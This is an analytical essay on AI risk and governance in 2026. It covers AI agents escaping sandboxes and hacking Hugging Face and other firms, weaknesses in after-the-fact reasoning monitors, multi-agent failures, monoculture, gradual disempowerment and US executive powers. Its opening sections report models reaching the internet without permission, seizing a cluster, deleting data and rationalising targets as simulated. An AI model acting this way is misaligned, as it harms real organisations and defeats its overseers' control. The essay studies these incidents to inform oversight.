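AISI had deliberately left internet access on, but OpenAI's agents got online even though the company had cut them off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion into Hugging Face mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

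An OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One internal team saw signs of this within days, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that traced the break-in to the company's own agents.

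OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A fourth case, from January, became known in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which had incorrectly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access.

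In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

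Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also attributed them to the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because this kind of reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

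None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. All happened in hacking exercises with the usual filters turned off, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other kinds of work. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four cases, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known precautions would greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's case fits that view less well because the isolation was in place and failed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, so the same tendencies could matter outside tests.

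### Models that stay inside the company

The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had no customers and no release date, so a law triggered by sales, publication or user numbers would not have covered it. To address this risk, a developer's duties have to begin during training or when the developer first uses the model.

The gap between internal and public models may be growing. In November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier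 models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Outsiders can do little to check these accounts. If they are accurate, release dates are becoming a worse guide to the frontier. A company that held back its strongest model would seem to be slowing down, but it might be using the model to write its code and help design the next one. Holding the model back would reduce the public's risk from criminals who might misuse it, but not from the model's own actions inside the company.

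Independent review currently depends on the developers' consent. Anthropic has given the non-profit evaluator METR broad access to records of its four incidents and permission to question employees. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

### Theft and leaked access

Keeping a model private also makes it worth stealing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave access to a small group of companies. Alongside it, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme meant to help defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

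People outside the approved group gained access to Claude Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's source said they belonged to a private online forum and kept using the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers' systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

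The forum users had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off, change the model's filters or review what they had done. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on private computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer might never find out. Strict limits on release do little good if the model leaks on the first day, and the Mythos case is still a worrying sign about the risk of theft because every partner and supplier with some access gives an intruder another way in.

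### Whether the models help attackers yet

In hacking, frontier models can already do much of what an attacker needs. AISI builds simulated networks on which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version arrived only a month after the original. These networks may be easier to attack than a well-defended company's, but the incidents of summer 2026 involved real systems.

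The evidence that AI raises the risk of biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This result is better evidence than a high score on a biology exam, because laboratory work requires manual skill and judgment that written answers do not test.

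But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If half the participants had AI help and about half of each group succeeded at a task, the success rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. An improvement from 50% to 60% would probably go undetected, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might use a model's advice better. And the models are now well over a year old, while the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 24 points since August 2025.

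The trial is a good reason to doubt that any novice with a 2025 chatbot could make a weapon, but it can't show that the models of late 2026 are equally unhelpful.

### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs help adapting to AI, in addition to limits on what models can do.

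Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so regulators can find the few companies able to build it. But a terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs only a model good enough for that job, even if it is years behind the best one, and the cost of matching any past model falls quickly. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner therefore thinks restrictions can delay misuse but not prevent it permanently.

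The lag of open-weight models gives a first estimate of the buffer. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Four months may be too low, because the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points at the recent trend of 14 points a year. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A buffer of roughly four to seven months therefore seems reasonable for an attacker who can afford to run the best open models.

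A poorer attacker also has to wait for prices to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C when a model can first do it, and an attacker can spend only B, the wait in months is about

12 × ln(C/B) / ln(13)

An attack that initially costs $100,000 to run would cost $10,000 after about 11 months and $1,000 after about 22 months. The buffer against each attacker lasts until open models have caught up and the attacker can afford to run the attack. These delays agree fairly well with Toner's remark that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

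Individual rates differ widely from the average, though. Epoch AI reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a 13-fold yearly rate. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the cost of a successful attack, which also takes the attacker's time and equipment and carries a risk of arrest.

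Now suppose that a new model can break into a type of control system that many hospitals use, and that equally capable open models will follow six months later. The hospitals hear about it on the first day, but need 12 months to replace or patch the equipment. The period in which an attack is possible is

12 − 6 = 6 months

Even if the developer warns the hospitals on the first day, they are still exposed for six months. If it waits three months to warn them, they finish three months later and are exposed for nine. If somebody steals the model on the first day, they are exposed for the full 12 months. In practice the danger shrinks as each hospital finishes the work, so it makes sense to start with those whose failure would cause the most deaths.

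Toner proposes two ways to get more time. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can forecast a capability before it arrives, which lets defenders start early. In the hospital example, a reliable forecast six months ahead would close the gap. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. The later trial suggests that the danger was less immediate than this implied, though months spent preparing for it would still be useful.

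The release of Mythos Preview shows how a delay can work. Glasswing's partners had the model in April, about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters against hacking. If open models trail by six to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability in October or November. Large software companies can fix a lot of code in that time, but a small hospital that has to wait for its equipment supplier to provide fixes may not have finished.

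Developers of open models could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. It would probably delay the risk, but possibly not for long.

The adaptation buffer does not help with agents that act harmfully inside a company. Toner excludes loss of control from the argument because people have often adapted to criminals using new tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Toner also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats came at once.

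### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

The buffer matters less if each new model helps defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI argued that models good at hacking can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that his company responded to the attack using a Chinese model on its own computers. A ban on capable open-weight models could have left the company without that model.

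Human caution helped too. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code didn't need a better model to do so, and UK AISI recommends ordinary security measures as the most effective response. But it also says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on someone being vigilant. An agent can submit code to a thousand projects, not all of which have a careful maintainer.

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, so we can infer little from its response about schools or water companies. It also responded after the break-in. A reader of Toner's essay similarly argued that defending with frontier models requires preparation because "automation isn't automatic". A model may find a flaw in an hour, but a hospital still has to test the repair and switch off a machine that patients need.

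Several kinds of evidence would show which side gains more:

- Researchers could let attackers and defenders use the same model on copies of real hospital networks, then give the defenders a model six months newer. If break-ins fell sharply only in the second case, defenders would need a head start, and delaying wider release would be worth its cost. If they fell in both, broad access would look better.
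- Security agencies could record, for each serious flaw that AI finds, when the first attack occurs and when most affected organisations have installed the repair. Attackers gain more if attacks increasingly come first.
- Governments could offer AI-assisted defence to randomly chosen hospitals and schools and count successful intrusions there and elsewhere. A comparison between Glasswing's partners and other companies would be less informative, because the partners probably had better security to begin with.
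- For biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with current models and more participants, and separately test whether AI helps laboratories to detect outbreaks and develop treatments sooner.

The answer may differ by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Defenders could therefore gain an advantage over attackers in hacking but remain at a disadvantage in biology, and a regulator would have reason to restrict protein models for longer than coding models.

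## Catastrophic risks that grow with adoption

Some dangers, unlike misuse by a single attacker, arise only when institutions adopt AI, and they grow as more institutions depend on it. Slow adoption postpones these dangers but does not by itself reduce them. A power company that takes 20 years to hand its controls to AI ends up as exposed as one that takes five, unless it uses the extra time to prepare.

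Widespread use of AI could lead to catastrophe in four ways. Many institutions could fail at once because they rely on the same model. Institutions could let AI act faster than people can check it. AI agents that behave well alone could behave badly in groups. And people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state.

### When every institution uses the same model

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each hospital's system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is

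0.01^10 = 10^−20

If ten hospitals each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, all ten will fail on the same day about once in 270 million billion years. If they all use one model and it causes every failure, they will fail together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year. Each hospital's failure rate is the same in both cases, so its managers could not tell from their own records which case they were in. But a hospital that fails can send ambulances to its neighbours only if they are still working.

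Most real cases lie in between. If the shared model causes only a tenth of each hospital's failures, all ten still fail together on about 0.1% of days, or roughly once every three years. Fixing all the hospitals' other faults would hardly change that figure.

Researchers call reliance on one model or a few similar ones algorithmic monoculture. It can cause trouble even when no model breaks down, because similar models tend to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes,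 compared with 80 for the agents.

Giving each agent different information can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave each agent in a group of nine its own number. With the Sol model, this raised average completions per group from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.12. This remedy does not work for every model, since Haiku agents made the same choice whatever numbers they received. Buying from several suppliers may not be enough either, if their models learned the same mistakes from similar data.

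A shared model can also become unavailable to every customer at once. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide because of an export order, although both were working normally.

### The November 2026 outages

A series of outages in November 2026 showed how many people one fault can affect, although nobody has shown that AI caused any of them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day.

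The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI and agents were not the cause.

AI's connection to the outage is indirect. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after the fixes were installed. The NSA said only that its network went down during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage was caused by fixing a real weakness that AI had helped defenders find.

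Organisations that run the same software learn of a flaw on the same day, and all have to repair it before attackers use it. They have little time to test the repair, so a faulty one could disable many of them in the same week. This is a mild form of correlated failure, and it will happen more often as AI finds flaws faster, even at organisations that do not use AI.

### Authority without time to check

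Institutions usually hand decisions to AI gradually. At first the AI makes suggestions and an employee checks each one. Most of the suggestions are right, so employees check less carefully and managers give them more cases. The managers may then cut the staff who could do the work without AI. A person still approves each decision, but eventually has too little time or independent information to disagree.

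The Flash Crash of 2010 showed that automated trading can move too fast for people to keep up. Regulators could respond with circuit breakers because a stock exchange can stop for a few minutes without much harm. Pausing a power grid, however, would cause the blackout its operators want to prevent. If AI has been balancing supply and demand for years, the power company also needs engineers who remember how to do it by hand.

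In war, people may have even less time. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform from the software company Palantir, to help find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many people work on targets at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time for human review was "exceedingly small".

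One of the strikes that day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

People who have seen the evidence disagree about AI's part in it. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that the school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. A fence had separated the two for about ten years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that data to set the coordinates. Officials thought human error was a more likely explanation than new technology.

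Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI, as EconoTimes recounts in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

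Both accounts could be true. People could have left the wrong label in the database, and Maven could have passed it on faster than anyone checked it. The mistake could also have happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA supplied outdated data that led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. So Minab is weak evidence that AI makes targeting less accurate.

Faster targeting can still do more harm at the same accuracy. Suppose one target record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and nobody notices. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make this mistake about once every ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 will make it about once a day. The loss of life in the Minab strike was terrible, though far smaller than in the catastrophes that worry AI researchers most. An outdated record and a hurried review would be even more dangerous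 in a system that warns a nuclear-armed state of incoming missiles.

### Agents that behave worse in groups

A hospital can test an AI agent before using it, but the test may not show how the agent will behave among others. The number of possible pairs among n agents is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 agents can form 4,950, about 110 times as many. Most pairs will never interact, but no developer can test all the pairs that might.

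Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. In one task they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients would cost at least

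(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager, which divided the work, and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent, which means about 16 or 17 more missed cases out of 28.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix those they noticed. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap, although the researchers relied on another AI model to identify these behaviours in the agents' records.

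Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Regulators do something similar when they require a company to name a safety officer. The study covers only Claude models and a few artificial tasks, so it can't show how often real teams fail.

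In the sepsis study, all the agents had the same goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. One setting was a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. When the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent serving everyone succeeded in 92.6% of cases. Separate agents succeeded in 56.9%, even though they could message each other.

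Adding agents could also reduce activity. In a setting where researchers shared a computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on some other models cancelled or shrank their colleagues' jobs without asking.

Better instructions solved much of the problem at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 agents to use information from other callers, to make the booking before ending the call, and not to send urgent patients elsewhere. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But the researchers could instruct every agent, which the clinic could not do if patients brought agents from five different companies. No one company would be responsible for the result, either.

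### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover or any single transformative advance in AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, people lose much of the influence that came from being needed.

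Firms could replace some workers with AI because their competitors have done so. As wages shrink, the government would depend less on taxing workers and more on taxing AI companies, so it would give more weight to what those companies want. It would also replace many officials with AI, removing people who could refuse to carry out a harmful policy. Citizens would still vote, but they could no longer strike effectively, and politicians would rely on AI analysis of which policies are possible. Each step could seem sensible, and any firm or country that refused to take it might fall behind.

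*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic needs. It stresses that many systems contribute to this outcome, so there may be no single agent or event for a regulator to stop.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, is that a superintelligent AI would cause disaster through one overwhelming event. The philosopher Toby Ord even defines existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that together pass a critical threshold. For example, over several years, fake news might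 weaken trust in public warnings while power companies lose the staff who could run the grid by hand. A cyberattack that the country would once have survived could then lead to collapse.

A government can look for decisive risks by testing the most capable models, but it has to examine the condition of its own institutions to find accumulative ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because AI companies need reliable electricity, working courts and customers with money. A society in serious decline might not provide these, so AI progress could stall before people lost control. But a stalled economy that can't function without AI would also be a disaster.

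The argument for gradual disempowerment is theoretical, and current data give it little direct support. AI assists in a small share of working hours, which suggests that the process has not gone far but doesn't show whether people could reverse it later.

### Learning from failures and switching systems off

Supporters of slow adoption can reply that using AI also builds experience and defences, because institutions find mistakes while the stakes are small, train their staff and improve their tools. After the Minab strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's main databases, which held the false label.

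Experience helps only if somebody checks the results. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess its operations afterwards can't know whether its AI tools make things better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military began using AI, although that does not prove AI caused the rise.

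Institutions learn much more from frequent failures than from rare ones. A hospital whose AI fails three or four times a year will soon have a routine for handling the failures. If the AI in all of a region's hospitals fails at the same time once in 30 years, few of the people on duty will have seen it happen before.

Another reply is that an institution can stop using a system that fails. This is often true early on. A law firm that dislikes its drafting tool can go back to writing its own documents next week. It gets harder once the institution has reorganised around the tool. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to process 10,000 claims a day and has kept enough staff to process 2,000 without it. If it switches the AI off for five days, it builds up a backlog of

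5 × (10,000 − 2,000) = 40,000 claims

If the AI can handle 1,000 extra claims a day once it is back on, clearing the backlog takes 40 days, and people without savings may go hungry in the meantime. Officials who know this will hesitate to switch off a system they suspect of making mistakes. An army at war has another reason to hesitate, because its enemy may not switch off its own system. After Minab, Central Command kept Maven and used it for more of the checking.

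Slow adoption makes withdrawal easier only if institutions keep the means to withdraw. It can also hide the danger, since a department that loses two experienced people a year may not notice that nobody is left who can do the job.

### Why rules for frontier developers are not enough

A law that applied only to frontier developers would miss most of these risks. At Minab, the critical mistake was in a military database, and nobody could have found it by testing an AI model. A developer may not know that every hospital in a region relies on its model, especially if the hospitals buy it through different software companies. It also can't tell whether a welfare office has kept enough staff to work without AI. The model doesn't have to be at the frontier either, since institutions often depend on old technology for decades.

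Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent. Of five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but the smallest, 3 points, on a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Someone therefore has to test the combination that people will use. *Dimensional Characterization* similarly argues that much of the work of preventing a gradual loss of control has to happen after developers release their models.

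Capability still matters, because institutions give more authority to AI that does better work. People need to constantly supervise a model that errs in one case in ten, but may soon stop supervising one that errs in one case in a thousand. Gradual disempowerment also requires AI that can replace people in most important jobs, which today's models cannot do. Some failures may become rarer as models improve, but more institutions will depend on the model when one occurs.

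Developers can reduce some of the danger by releasing updates in stages. If a developer sends an update to 5% of hospitals first and waits a week, a serious fault is likely to affect a few hospitals instead of all of them. A law could require staged releases for models that many essential services use, and also place duties on the services.

### Signs of growing dependence

Ordinary adoption statistics count users and hours, so they would give little warning of these dangers. Other measures would be more useful:

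- Shared suppliers. Regulators could find out what share of a region's hospitals, banks or power companies would lose an essential service if one model stopped working. They would have to include models built into other companies' software.
- Joint failures. If ten hospitals fail independently on 1% of days, two of them should fail on the same day only about 45 × 0.01² × 365 ≈ 1.6 times a year. If regulators count 15 such pairs, spread over separate days, the hospitals probably share a weakness, and there may still be time to fix it before all ten fail at once.
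- Time for review. A fall in the time staff spend on each consequential decision is a warning sign if they also approve nearly everything. A low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. Regulators could insert known errors and count how many the staff catch.
- Agents dealing with agents. Companies could report how many payments, bookings or orders their agents make with other agents without a person approving them.
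- Human bargaining power. Governments could track how much of their revenue comes from taxes on work, and how many essential jobs people could stop by going on strike. These numbers change slowly and for many reasons, so they are better suited to showing a trend over ten years than to triggering a rule.

Regulators could test whether institutions can still stop using AI. They could ask a hospital to work without AI for a day, with the system on standby in case patients were in danger, and count how many patients the hospital treated. If hospitals treated 80% of their usual number of patients in 2027 but only 30% in 2032, they would be losing the ability to switch AI off, even if the AI had not yet made a serious mistake.

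## Executive and emergency powers as faster instruments

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. About 24 hours later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user. California, by comparison, needed 12 months to bring its frontier AI law into effect. If officials can always move this fast, a slow legislature matters much less, at least for dangers that a few companies can stop.

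Commerce could act because Congress had passed an export control law in 2018. The executive branch has several other powers it can use quickly, but Congress designed none of them for frontier models.

### What each power permits

- Executive orders. A president can give federal agencies new instructions in a day, but cannot impose duties on private companies without authority from the Constitution or a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.
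- Export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately through a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that this power concerns activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has often used it to block chip sales to China. The act exempts such decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge an agency in court, though they can still argue that the government violated the Constitution.
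- The Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can make companies fill defence orders before other orders, and can demand information about an industry. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Neither power clearly allows a president to stop a model's release.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, a president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This suits a Chinese developer much better than an American one with American customers. The act also exempts most informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, so a president can't count on judges to read it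 broadly.
- Supply-chain risk designations. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its contracts if it thinks an adversary could use the supplier's products for sabotage. The supplier can still sell to the public, but other defence contractors may have to stop using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

### The June order and the shutdown

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Agencies had 60 days to design this voluntary framework. The order creates no mandatory licence and no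 right to enforce it in court.

The law professor J. Benton Heath points out in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, although it is often described as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have the model to themselves, so a covered model might never reach the public.

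The order's timing also leaves a gap for models that developers use only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A company can ask whether a model still in development is covered, but the government gets access before a planned release.

Ten days after the order, Commerce used a much stronger power. War on the Rocks reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A letter from Commerce reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and required a licence for any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to access Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

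Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

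The government treated OpenAI more gently. On 26 June it had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

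Adam Conner of the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after the shutdown, which supports his argument, although the company might have agreed anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the programme as involuntary preapproval, so the criticism is not only partisan.

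### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as the group's Joe Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

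On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government cited a draft executive order, which it also withheld, as the programme's legal authority.

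Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But that does not explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers or how long a review may last. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute needs access to American models to test them.

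### Two courts on the Pentagon's designations

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. The government acted under two laws, and the two cases went to different courts.

In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in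 mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

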